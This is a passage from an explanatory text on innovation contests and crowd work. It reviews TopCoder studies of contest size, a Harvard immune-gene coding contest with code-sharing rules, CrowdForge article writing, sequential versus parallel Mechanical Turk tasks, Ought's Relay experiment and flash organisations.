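Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007. They studied short, regular competitions on problems that TopCoder's staff and consultants had designed, rather than the contests on real research problems that TopCoder has also hosted, including one for Harvard in genomics. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. A program earned points only if it passed a large set of automatic tests, and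 the points available fell from the moment the programmer opened the problem.

TopCoder usually had several hundred people competing at once, divided into virtual "rooms" of at most 20. Everyone in a division worked on the same problems, but programmers competed mainly against others in their own room, whose names and skill ratings they could see. Boudreau and colleagues studied the higher of two divisions and treated each room's work on one problem as a separate contest, which gave them 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

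Boudreau and colleagues needed room sizes to differ for reasons unrelated to how well people would perform. Sizes differed partly because the number of entrants rarely divided evenly, and partly because some people registered but dropped out before seeing the problems or knowing whom they would face. From 2004, TopCoder also assigned people to rooms at random, after trying other methods, including grouping them by skill. The researchers compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for differences in the competitors' skill ratings. The table shows the estimated change in points for each extra competitor.

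| Score in the room | All problems | Problems from one domain | Problems from several domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, so going from 15 to 20 competitors would lower it by about 8%. Scores fell throughout the distribution, with each extra competitor lowering the median by 1.7 points and the 90th percentile by 9.4. The best score in a room fell by only 0.9 points per extra competitor, and the true effect could easily be zero. Best-of-many reasoning predicts this smaller fall, because extra attempts partly make up for the general decline.

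Competitors could also lower one another's scores directly. After the programming period, they had 15 minutes to look for test cases that would make a rival's program fail. If one did, the rival lost all the points for that problem. More people could attack each program in a larger room, so Boudreau and colleagues repeated the analysis with the scores from before these attacks. The average score still fell by 4.7 points per additional competitor.

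Less effort is the most likely explanation, though nobody measured effort directly. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so effort here means concentration, not hours. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the fall was just as large in contests without cash prizes. TopCoder published everyone's results, and some employers used its skill ratings to choose programmers, so people had other reasons to care about their rank.

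### Problems that combine several fields

TopCoder classified its problems using 16 domains of knowledge, such as geometry, sorting and graph theory. About half belonged to a single domain, and these often had a standard solution method. In one, solvers had to work out how far a stack of playing cards could extend over the edge of a table, which requires a well-known mathematical series. Of the 264 submissions, 82% were correct.

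In another problem, competitors had to find the probability of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, which combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests. One competitor wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently". Boudreau and colleagues argue that such problems are more uncertain, because no one knows in advance which approach will work or who will find it.

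The estimates fit this argument. On single-domain problems, each extra competitor lowered even the best score by an estimated 5.5 points. On multi-domain problems, each one raised the best score by an estimated 2.2 points. The difference between these effects is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gain is much less certain. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.9 points for the gain, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The study is therefore stronger evidence against adding competitors on routine problems than for adding them on uncertain ones.

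The number of domains also may not measure uncertainty. Scores did vary more on multi-domain problems, and the highest-rated person in a room seemed less likely to win, by about 7% for each extra domain, though the latter estimate was not statistically significant. But the basketball problem was clearly harder than the one about playing cards, as well as less standard, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. Perhaps extra rivals are less discouraging when a problem is so hard that hardly anyone else submits a solution.

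The results also cover a narrow range of sizes, since 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people. By the Gumbel formula, going from 15 to 20 entrants adds only an eighth as much as going from 10 to 100. Boudreau and colleagues found a similar fall in the average when they added some contests with fewer than 15 or more than 20 competitors, but this is little evidence about the Netflix Prize, which had thousands of teams. InnoCentive's solvers did not know how many others were trying, so extra rivals may have discouraged them less. But they could spend 100 hours on a problem or none, so they had more room to reduce their effort than a programmer has in 75 minutes.

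### Strong solvers may respond differently

A later TopCoder study, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015), analysed individuals instead of rooms. It covered 2,775 programmers in 755 contests with cash prizes from 2005 to 2007, when room assignments were random. It estimated how each person's total score on the three problems would change if a room grew from 17 to 19 people.

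When more rivals were added, the weakest programmers in the division hardly responded, those in the middle did worse, and the most skilled did better. This matches a standard economic model of contests between people of different ability. Weak competitors have little chance of winning, so another rival changes almost nothing for them. People in the middle already face many close rivals, and one more makes their effort less worthwhile. The strongest can usually win without doing their best, but have to work harder to stay ahead of a larger group. The average still fell because only about 5% of the observations came from people skilled enough to improve.

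The researchers then used a fitted model to simulate larger rooms. When a room grew from 14 to 25 people, the average score fell by 41 points, while the expected score of the most skilled competitor rose by 386. If the prize grew in proportion to the room, the average rose too, by 113 points.

These simulations should be treated with caution because few real rooms had fewer than 16 people and none had more than 20. The model also assumes that skill determines how well people do, yet skill explains only a third of the variation in real scores. Most rooms probably had nobody near the top of the skill scale, where the predicted gains are largest. This may be why the earlier study found that adding a competitor to a room barely changed the best score. Still, the two studies together suggest that a seeker who can attract a few very strong entrants should worry less about the total number.

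TopCoder's rooms also show that a seeker can get many attempts at a problem while each solver has few direct rivals. A seeker could put one problem to 400 people in 20 rooms, give a prize in each room, and still use the best of all 400 entries. If the seeker split the same money between the rooms, Terwiesch and Xu's formulas for ideation and trial-and-error projects imply that each solver would work about 5% less than in a single contest with one large prize, because the smaller prize slightly outweighs the better chance of winning it. But first place in a room also brings recognition, which costs the seeker nothing. If solvers care about recognition as much as TopCoder's seem to, small rooms could keep more of them trying.

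### Similar attempts, losers' work and the cost of judging

Terwiesch and Xu's model treats the random terms as independent, but real solvers often try the same methods. As with Kaggle entries, a correlation of r between attempts multiplies the advantage of choosing the best by about √(1 − r). With r = 0.75 the advantage halves, so going from 10 to 100 entrants adds about 11.5 points instead of 23. With the 15-point loss of effort assumed earlier, the seeker would do better with ten entrants. Recruiting people who will try different methods may therefore help more than recruiting more people. *Inducing Variety* notes that research on contest design has focused almost entirely on effort, and shows that well-chosen prizes can also encourage suppliers to try different approaches.

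The seeker in the model also has no reason to care about the losers' work. In the earlier trial-and-error example, fifty solvers together spend $9,800 on experiments to win $10,000, and 49 of them get nothing. Some of their work may be useful to them later, and Boudreau and colleagues recommend offering benefits such as learning and a public record of skill, so that people who don't win have a reason to return. But solvers who can't see one another's results may also repeat the same failed experiments, which a company could avoid by running the experiments itself. The model doesn't include this repetition.

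Terwiesch and Xu suggest a contest in two rounds to reduce the loss of effort. Many solvers would enter the first round with proposals that take fairly little work, and the seeker would invite the most promising few to a second. The finalists would have a good chance of winning and so a reason to work hard. This could also spare the losers much of their work, if the seeker can recognise a promising proposal early.

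A seeker may also want more than one entry. If it cares about the average quality of all entries, open entry is not optimal for any of the three kinds of project. In the Netflix Prize, though, even a poor model could be useful when blended with others. *Innovation Tournaments with Multiple Contributors* (Ales, Cho and Körpeoğlu, 2021) analyses when a seeker that can use several solutions should restrict entry.

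Finally, someone has to judge the entries, and without an automatic test an expert may need hours for each one. Terwiesch and Xu include a cost for each solver the seeker recruits, and the same formula works if the cost is for judging each entry. In an ideation project, the best number of solvers is about (m − a) divided by this cost, measured in the same units as quality. With m = 10 and a = 6.8, a cost of 0.05 per entry gives 64 solvers, while a cost of 0.2 gives 16. This assumes that the judge always picks the best entry, and more entries may help much less if the judge is unreliable.

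## A Harvard genomics contest: outside programmers and shared code

*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) describes a TopCoder contest on a real problem from a Harvard Medical School researcher, whereas the TopCoder studies of contest size used exercises that the company had designed. In two weeks, programmers with almost no background in biology wrote software that was slightly more accurate than the researcher's own program and far faster. As an experiment, the organisers let some solvers see their rivals' code and hid it from others.

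### From immune genes to strings of letters

The immune system can recognise a huge variety of invaders despite starting with a limited number of genes. Each antibody-producing cell builds its own antibody genes by joining short pieces of DNA called gene segments. For one part of the antibody, the heavy chain, it joins one segment from each of three sets. Humans have fewer than 100 heavy-chain segments, but cells also add or lose a few letters of DNA at the joins, and other letters mutate. The body could in principle make around 10³⁰ different molecules this way.

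Researchers who study these genes need to work out which segments each one came from, a step called annotation. This is hard because many segments are short and the mutations disguise them. Ramy Arnaout, a pathologist at Harvard, had written an annotation program called idAb. According to Harvard Medical School's 2013 press release, *Unique collaboration shows that hurdles in basic science can be solved outside*, he nevertheless expected to need more and more computing power and staff as the data grew. A typical experiment produced about 100,000 sequences. The organisers wanted a program that could annotate that many in 30 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, at least as accurately as existing tools.

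The organizers removed all the biology from the problem before giving it to solvers. The new version described 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining three shorter strings, one from each of the sets A, B and C. Some letters had been inserted or deleted at the joins, and others had changed. The solver's program had to identify the three original strings in each long one.

Suppose, for example, that set A includes GATTACA, set B includes TGG, and set C includes both AACCT and AAGCT. Joining GATTACA, TGG and AACCT, but dropping the last letter of GATTACA and inserting a C in its place, gives GATTACCTGGAACCT. A good program could work back to the three originals. But if a mutation also turned AACCT into AAGCT, even the best program would choose the wrong string from set C, so perfect accuracy was impossible.

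The organisers generated the test sequences by computer, so they knew the right answers. They used all the known segments and copied the rates of insertion, deletion and mutation found in real antibody genes. As in Kaggle's contests, one hidden test set provided the leaderboard scores and another decided the final ranking. The score was a weighted sum of accuracy and speed, and solvers knew how it worked. The prizes totalled $6,000, and none was more than $500.

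### A large gain in speed and a small one in accuracy

The contest attracted 733 people from 69 countries, and 122 of them submitted a total of 654 programs. None of the 122 was a computational biologist, and only five said they came from research and development or the life sciences.

Three computer scientists later examined the code and found ten basic techniques, which solvers had used in 89 combinations. One technique was to slide a short string along the long one and count the mismatched letters at each position. Another used special processor instructions to compare up to 16 letters at once. Programs that combined more techniques tended to score higher, although this may be partly because better programmers knew more techniques.

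Lakhani and colleagues compared the final programs with idAb and with a tool based on MegaBLAST, a widely used program from the US National Institutes of Health. MegaBLAST was 72% accurate and idAb 77%. Thirty entries beat MegaBLAST, 16 beat idAb, and eight reached 80%, close to the maximum possible. The best entries made about an eighth fewer errors than idAb.

The improvement in speed was much larger. MegaBLAST took more than four hours to annotate a million sequences, and idAb took 47 minutes. The entries that were at least as accurate as these tools took 89 seconds on average, and the three fastest took 16 seconds, which is nearly 1,000 times faster than MegaBLAST and 178 times faster than idAb. The comparison with idAb is the fairer measure of progress, because idAb was written for this task and MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool.

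Some of this speed may have come from ordinary good programming. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (Blasco, Endres and colleagues, 2019) describes a later contest to speed up a program that groups similar antibodies. Translating the original program from Python to C++, a faster language, made it about ten times faster. But the winning entry was more than 100,000 times faster than the original, mainly because it avoided most of the comparisons between antibodies. A laboratory could have got the tenfold speedup by hiring a competent programmer, but probably not the larger one.

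The contest was also cheap for Harvard, with prize money of about $2.24 for each hour the solvers reported working, but it did not save much work overall. Lakhani said in the press release that a laboratory would normally hire a postdoctoral researcher for such a problem, and that the researcher might need well over a year. The 122 solvers reported spending 22 hours each, or 2,684 hours in total, which is also well over a year of full-time work for one person.

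### How much the specialists did

Neither figure includes the time specialists spent preparing the contest. Arnaout helped to develop the problem, and two people from TopCoder, Mike Lydon and Lars Backstrom, helped to write the problem statement and create the test data. The team had to know that annotation was holding up research, that someone could solve it separately from the rest of the biology, and which features of real genes the artificial sequences needed. The remaining problem was string matching, in which TopCoder's programmers were experts. As with Merck's contest on Kaggle, the preparation had greatly reduced the expertise distance. The result shows that programmers can solve a programming problem that comes from biology, but it is only weak evidence that outsiders can do the biology itself.

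Lakhani and colleagues don't report how long the preparation took, but a later project gives a better idea of what such work involves. Hill, Loh and colleagues (2017), in *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development*, wanted to speed up PLINK, a program that looks for links between genetic variants and diseases. The team, from the drug company Pfizer, Harvard and elsewhere, prepared its first contest in several steps:

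1. They interviewed people who used PLINK and found out which type of analysis mattered most.
2. They measured where the program spent its time. One statistical calculation took about 80% of it.
3. They extracted that calculation from about 98,000 lines of code and replaced the specialised genetic file format with plain numbers.
4. They created test data and a formula for scoring speed and accuracy.

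In ten days, 56 people submitted programs for a share of $10,000. The five winning programs did the calculation 18 to 45 times faster. The team then paid the top scorer another $2,500 to build his code into PLINK, but the whole program became only 3.8 times faster on the team's computers. The other 20% of the work took as long as before, so even an instant calculation would have made PLINK only five times faster. The team ran two smaller contests on other parts of the work and spread the final program across many processors. This cut the time for one analysis from 4.8 hours to 29 seconds.

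The specialists had in effect divided the problem into parts and used contests to solve some of them. They also ran into the difficulty Simon had warned about. In at least one case, a solver improved the result on their own part by removing code that the wider project needed, and someone who understood the whole program had to notice this.

Removing the biology from a problem can also make it harder to solve. Blasco and colleagues note that specialist detail discourages people from entering but gives useful clues to those who do. The winner of the antibody-grouping contest used the fact that some families of antibodies never belong in the same group. In the Harvard contest, some solvers found that they scored better if their programs favoured shorter strings from set B. A programmer who knows only about strings can't tell whether such a pattern comes from biology or from the method used to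 generate the test data, so a specialist has to check.

A specialist also has to check whether a higher score helps the research. In another contest that Blasco and colleagues describe, solvers had to predict the activity of 11,350 genes from measurements of 970 others. The winning method was clearly more accurate than the existing one. The researchers had hoped it would also help them find known connections between genes and treatments such as drugs, but they found no significant difference between the two methods on that test.

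### Keeping code secret or sharing it

The organisers of the immune-gene contest used it to study what happens when solvers can copy from one another. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, divided the 733 people at random into three groups with similar skill ratings. Each group had $2,000 in prizes and worked on the same problem under different rules:

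- In the secret group, solvers could see one another's scores but not their code, and could not communicate.
- In the sharing group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it, along with its score. Half the prize money went to the best programs, and half to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.
- In the mixed group, solvers worked in secret for the first week. In the second week they could read all the code, including the first week's.

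The final scores in the table combine speed and accuracy on a 100-point scale.

| Result | Secret | Mixed | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

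About 14% of the group that had to share code submitted a program, compared with 19% of the group that worked in secret. Boudreau and Lakhani report this difference as significant, especially after adjusting for skill, but a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance.

The difference in effort is clearer. Active solvers submitted an average of 3.0 programs each in the sharing group and 6.9 in the secret group. Those in the sharing group also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 on average against 14.1. Both averages are hard to reconcile with the 22 hours in the 2013 paper, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure. The prizes for the best programs were only half as large in the sharing group, which may explain part of the lower effort.

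Some solvers may also have delayed submitting to avoid helping their rivals. In a talk summarised in Joho the Blog's *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), Lakhani said that one member of the sharing group admitted holding work back until the end. That person won the top prize in the second week and was criticised for it on the contest's forum. The drawback of holding back was that solvers could get a score only by submitting a program.

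Despite the lower effort, the sharing group produced the best programs. Of its 33 active solvers, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at 34 programs each on average. The gains were all near the top, as the median score was slightly lower than in the secret group. The lower median would not matter to a seeker who needs only one good program, but the leading entries were fairly similar. According to Joho the Blog, Lakhani said that the best program came from the sharing group and that the next five were derived from it.

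The sharing group also tried fewer approaches, meaning combinations of the ten techniques. This was partly because it submitted fewer programs, but its programs were also more alike. Two submissions picked at random had about a 15% chance of using the same approach in the sharing group, compared with 10% in the secret group. Boudreau and Lakhani report that every program in the sharing group used an approach from the better half of all those tried. This partly reflects their ranking method, because they ranked each approach by the best score anyone had achieved with it, and the sharing group had the highest scores.

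The 2013 paper attributes the value of a large contest to the number of independent attempts, but in the experiment two of the three groups could read rivals' code for at least a week. The 30 programs that beat MegaBLAST were therefore not 30 independent successes.

### When each rule is likely to work better

Solvers who share their work can improve on the best approach found so far, but they may all start refining an early success and never find a better alternative. Those who work independently are more likely to try different approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of aircraft landing gear. Engineers developed at least four types in parallel before they settled on retractable wheels. If they had all copied and refined the best early design with fixed wheels, they might have taken much longer to develop retractable ones.

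When nobody knows how to solve a problem, sharing code may lower the seeker's chance of getting a solution, because fewer approaches are tried. Suppose each approach has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, with the secret group's 27 approaches, and about 62% with the sharing group's 19. But if several approaches are already known to work and the seeker wants the best version, the extra variety is worth much less than the chance to build on other people's code.

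Boudreau and Lakhani therefore suggest sharing when people already know roughly which approach is best and can gain a lot by reusing one another's work. They suggest secrecy when the seeker needs a wide range of experiments. The immune-gene problem was well suited to sharing because working programs already existed, solvers could copy code exactly, and an automatic score showed at once which code was worth copying. Many InnoCentive problems were poorly suited to it because the company's own approaches had failed and nobody knew what would work. InnoCentive's solvers also had inventions to sell, so they would have had good reason to stay away if rivals could read their proposals.

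The mixed group started in secret and shared code later, much as the Netflix teams competed separately and then merged. It had almost as many active solvers and approaches as the secret group. Lakhani said in his talk that the mixed group's scores jumped once the code became visible, but its best score was still well below the sharing group's. One week may have been too short to make full use of the shared code, or the sharing group may have been lucky.

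The experiment had only one group under each rule, so luck is hard to rule out. If the rules made no difference, the best scores of the three groups would still come out in this order one time in six. A single exceptional programmer in the sharing group could also have raised the scores of everyone who copied from them, so the group's many high scores are not independent evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the sharing group's better performance.

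The experiment provides stronger evidence about how people behave. When solvers could read one another's code, they did so extensively, submitted fewer programs and concentrated on fewer approaches. To find out when sharing code leads to a better solution, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several groups under each rule, on some problems where a good approach is already known and others where it isn't.

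## Experiments with divided, sequential and parallel crowd work

Every programmer in the Harvard contest, including those who copied rivals' code, worked on the whole problem. In other experiments, each person did only a small part of a job, or spent a few minutes on it before passing it on. Most of these experiments used cheap tasks, such as writing a short article, so researchers could have the same job done in several ways and compare the results, which few seekers can afford to do with a real research problem.

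### Articles written in small pieces

In 2010 the most common payment for a task on Mechanical Turk was three cents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to get more complicated work from the people who did these small tasks. In 2011 they presented CrowdForge, a system that builds a job out of three kinds of task:

- In a partition task, a worker divides the job into parts, for example by writing the outline of an article.
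- In a map task, workers do the same small piece of work for each part, such as finding one fact for each heading.
- In a reduce task, a worker combines several results into one, for example by turning the facts under a heading into a paragraph.

The person who commissions the job chooses the order of these steps but doesn't need to know the parts in advance, because a worker supplies them in the partition task. The method still needs parts that hardly affect one another, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

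The researchers used CrowdForge to produce five articles about New York City. One worker wrote each outline, several others each submitted a single fact with a link to its source, and others wrote the paragraphs, which the software joined. For comparison, eight workers each wrote a whole article alone, for about the same pay as a whole group. Fifteen other workers rated each article from 1 to 5 on its facts, language, structure and general appeal.

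| | Divided work | One writer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5 | 8 |
| Average cost of an article | $3.26 | $3.05 |
| Average number of tasks | 36 | 1 |
| Average length in words | 658 | 393 |
| Average rating | 4.01 | 3.75 |

The divided articles scored about as well as the Simple English Wikipedia's article on the city, which got 3.95. Their advantage over the articles by single writers only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Their ratings also varied less, and fewer were poor.

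This result doesn't show that dividing the work is better than holding a small contest. A seeker with eight individual articles would use the best one, not the average one, and the wider spread of quality among single writers makes a very good article more likely, but paying all eight writers would have cost $24.40. The divided articles were also about two-thirds longer, which may have raised their ratings. A single writer on a fixed fee had little reason to write more.

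An early mistake in divided work can also damage everything that follows, as a bad outline did in one of the five articles. To test a remedy, the researchers had twenty workers independently write outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty others each received three of these outlines and built a new one using only elements from them. When further workers compared an original outline with a merged one, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time.

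Merging removed the worst outlines and improved the best. The top original outline won 74% of its comparisons, while three merged outlines won more than that, one of them 90%. The researchers didn't directly test merging against a vote for the best of the same three outlines. But the result suggests that choosing one outline would have wasted good ideas in the other two, much as choosing one model would have done in the Netflix Prize.

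The researchers then tried a job that they thought might be too hard for the system. They wanted workers to turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a newspaper story. The paper was about how social influence affects which songs become popular. With two journalists, the researchers designed 31 subtasks, which took 262 contributions and cost about $100. Workers couldn't manage the whole paper, so the researchers gave them the abstract or a single experiment, along with an example of what to write. On a seven-point scale, expert raters gave the opening paragraphs between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4.

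None of these openings or descriptions mentioned the important finding that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's lead author said that many professional reporters had missed it too, so dividing the work may not have caused the omission. But a worker who has seen only one part of a paper cannot easily notice what the story leaves out.

### Improving earlier work or starting afresh

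Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) also used Mechanical Turk, for a small test of best-of-many reported in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*. They tested three kinds of task, each in two versions. In the sequential version, each worker saw what earlier workers had produced and could build on it. In the parallel version, workers couldn't see each other's attempts, as in most contests. Every worker faced the whole problem in both versions, so neither version divided it.

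| Task and measure | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions: average rating of the winning description (out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Company names: average rating of all names (out of 10) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Company names: best name for a headphone company (out of 10) | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Blurred text: words correct when the most common guess wins | 65% | 62% |
| Blurred text: words correct if someone always picked the right guess when there was one | 71% | 76% |

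For each of 30 images, six workers wrote factual descriptions for two cents each, and others voted to find the best. In the sequential version, each new writer started from the best description so far, while in the parallel version all six worked independently. The sequential version produced better final descriptions (p = 0.04), seemingly because they were longer. They averaged 336 characters, compared with 241 in the parallel version, and this accounts for the whole difference in ratings. Writers in both versions spent about the same time, but those who started with a decent text could use that time to add details. In both versions, the votes for each image cost 25 cents and the writing cost 12.

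For the second task, Little and colleagues invented six companies and asked six workers to suggest five names for each. In the sequential version, the names got better as workers saw more examples, and the last worker's names averaged 6.7, compared with 6.2 for the parallel version. But workers in the parallel version, working independently, produced the best name for four of the six companies.

Earlier suggestions seem to have narrowed people's ideas. For an online chat company, the first worker in the sequence put "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. The first three independent workers used it in only three of their 15 names. Someone who starts from a sensible idea will probably produce another sensible one, which raises average quality, but is less likely to try a strange idea that turns out to be excellent.

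A rough comparison of these two effects assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution. The best of 30 names is then on average about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. The standard deviation was about 0.82 in the sequential version and 0.95 in the parallel one. With 30 names for each company, the expected best is therefore about 8.1 in both versions. With 1,000 names, it would be about 9.1 in the sequential version and 9.3 in the parallel one, assuming that the means and standard deviations stayed the same as more people joined.

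By this calculation, independent work had almost no advantage at the size of the experiment, and its wins for four of the six companies could easily be luck. Little and colleagues also warn that a normal distribution fits badly near the top of a scale that ends at 10. The experiment gives a plausible reason why independent attempts should produce more outstanding answers, but only weak evidence that they do.

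In the third task, 16 workers tried to read each of 12 heavily blurred passages. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but by the eighth worker in the sequence it had become something like "Please do ask anything you need me". Later workers kept most of this, and the final version had only 30% of the words right. Several people working independently read the same passage almost perfectly. One participant said of another passage that it was hard to see anything except the words already filled in.

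On average, the parallel and sequential versions were about equally accurate at reading blurred text, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the last two rows of the table suggest that parallel work depends more on the evaluator. An evaluator who always chose the right guess when there was one would have improved the parallel result by 14 percentage points and the sequential result by only 6.

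The programmers in the Harvard contest could use an automatic score to decide what to copy, but the people reading blurred text couldn't tell whether an earlier guess was right. Little and colleagues suggest a compromise in which several chains of workers start separately and later workers continue only the best one. The outlines for the oil spill article were similarly written independently and then merged. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) describes how designers now borrow such arrangements when they link several calls to a language model.

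### Ten minutes on a hard problem

Ought, a research organisation, studied the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that people can solve complex intellectual problems by repeatedly dividing them into subtasks that others can solve without knowing what the subtasks are for. This is much stricter than ordinary division of labour, in which an engineer who designs a car's brakes knows that they are for a car. Ought was interested partly because AI systems that worked in small, readable steps might be easier to supervise.

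Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two web applications for these experiments. Mosaic made people organise their work as questions and subquestions. Relay imposed no such structure, so that Ought could see what strategies people came up with.

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment in sequential work. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple problem is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem, study the notes and code left by earlier players, and add something useful before the next player took over. Project Euler could check any answer automatically, so judging was easy.

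The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about 12 hours for each solved problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, one person could have worked through all 40 in about 13 to 60 hours. The comparison is rough, because only 25 of the problems had more than five turns and the players might have solved some with more turns.

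Some relays went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and reached the right answer in three turns. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled making the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for primes, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem.

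In other relays, players spent most of their time reading. The same participant sometimes opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step and spent the whole turn trying to understand it. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for later players. The longest relay, with 41 players, made substantial progress but never reached the answer, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. The problem was too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

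Goldhaber and Evans think that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when players are inexperienced, but that people might improve with practice at dividing problems and writing notes. In the discussion below their article, a project member said the experiment had not been very informative about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results. Ought decided not to continue with Relay.

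The experiment also only partly tested decomposition. Players inherited the whole problem in its current state and did not have to divide it into self-contained parts. Mosaic was a closer test because each person saw one question and not the rest of the tree. In a later update on experiments in factored cognition, Ought suggested that larger trees, more varied evidence and different instructions for participants should improve the results. It therefore remains unclear whether the method fails on hard problems or Ought's version was still too limited.

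### Plans that no longer fit

CrowdForge's designers decided the order of the steps before anyone started. A fixed plan like this, called a workflow, can help skilled people as well as those doing three-cent tasks. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) hired 22 designers, user researchers and programmers online and assigned them to six teams. Each team had to turn a sketch into a working web application for planning parties. Three teams followed a workflow that specified each step, who was responsible for it and what they had to pass on. The other three planned the work themselves.

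All six teams produced acceptable applications, but the teams with a workflow took an average of 13 hours of work, and the self-managed teams took almost 24. The self-managed teams skipped useful steps, such as testing the finished software on users, and some people invented work while they waited for colleagues. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.05, the lowest value this test can give with three teams on each side). However, the slowest workflow team finished only 17 minutes ahead of the fastest self-managed one. The researchers also gave the workflow teams a good plan worked out in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the plan is wrong.

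Three of the same researchers later examined that problem in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018), which argues that workflows constrain complex work because the best plan often changes as people learn more. According to 1cademy's summary of the study, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers sometimes saw a better option but couldn't adopt it because the workflow was too rigid. They also tended to think about their own step instead of the final product, because the workflow was designed to let each of them finish a step alone. This is close to Simon's warning about neglected interactions, but here the workers noticed the problem and couldn't act on it.

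One approach is to keep the workflow but let people change it. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists some of the researchers' own suggestions, including a "panic button" for workers who think the task needs redesigning and a way to send work back to an earlier stage. Another approach is to let workers decide how to divide each task. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) tested this with a system called Turkomatic and found that workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful. Results improved substantially when the person commissioning the work corrected the plan. In Mechanical Novel, a system for writing short stories, workers repeatedly choose a broad goal for improving the story, divide that goal into small edits, and then reconsider. In a field experiment, this produced better stories than a workflow in which workers simply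 kept revising.

*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) describes the most ambitious attempt. The researchers had first tried fixed workflows on open-ended projects, but the teams kept failing because nobody could fully divide the work in advance. They then gave online workers a hierarchy of roles. Any worker could copy the plan, edit the copy and send it to the person one level up, who decided whether to adopt the changes.

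Three leaders from outside the research team each used this system for a six-week project. One produced a tablet application for ambulance crews to send reports to a hospital, another a storytelling card game, and the third a website for planning business workshops. The projects employed 93 online workers for 3,261 hours and cost between $6,650 and $46,191. The plans changed 566 times. For example, tests of the ambulance application with local users showed that it didn't suit the most serious injuries, so the team added 15 tasks to redesign it.

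The card game shows how a hidden interaction can appear after the work has been divided. Its leaders hired 12 poets to write a short verse for each card, then realised that the verses needed a consistent tone, so they created a new role for another poet to review the verses and make them a coherent set. A fixed workflow could have included this step only if someone had foreseen the problem.

Independent reviewers judged all three products acceptable, although the workshop project was scaled back to stay within its budget and schedule. Valentine and colleagues set out to show only that such organisations could do complex work, and they had no comparison group to test whether alternatives were better. Some workers also complained that constant changes had replaced careful planning. Ordinary workers made only about 9% of the changes, team leads 68% and project leaders 22%. (These shares are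 calculated from the figures for each project; the article's text swaps the shares for workers and project leaders.) So even with an editable plan, people with a wider view of the project still did most of the replanning.

### What divided work offers an overseer

A reader who doubts a sentence in a CrowdForge article can look up the facts the writer received and follow the links to their sources. A winning contest entry may offer nothing similar. But a visible step can still be hard to check. In the longest relay, 41 programmers could see all the code, and the mistake survived. A test for prime numbers is easier to check, because someone can try it on numbers already known to be prime or not. Visible steps therefore help an overseer most when each has its own test, though the overseer still has to check whether the steps fit together.

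Dividing a problem can also make use of people who wouldn't take on the whole job. CrowdForge's designers asked workers for a table comparing family cars on criteria such as safety and reliability. They couldn't get anyone to produce one alone, even for more money than they paid an entire group, so a contest for the same table would have failed for lack of entrants. When they split the job into 54 tasks, workers completed it for $3.70.

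However, these workers may have been unwilling rather than unable to do the whole job. Ought's players could have solved many of their problems alone. Little and colleagues had hoped that the blurred passages would be too hard for any one person, but some people read them almost perfectly. None of these experiments shows a group solving an intellectual problem that no member could have solved alone. The flash organisations come closest, since few people can program a tablet application, design it and advise on medical privacy law, but their members already had the skills for most of the parts.

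Divided work also wastes less effort than a contest. In CrowdForge, a worker who finds one useful fact has contributed to the article even if somebody else writes it better. Unlike most contest entrants, workers normally earn something for each task they complete, although often less than the minimum wage.

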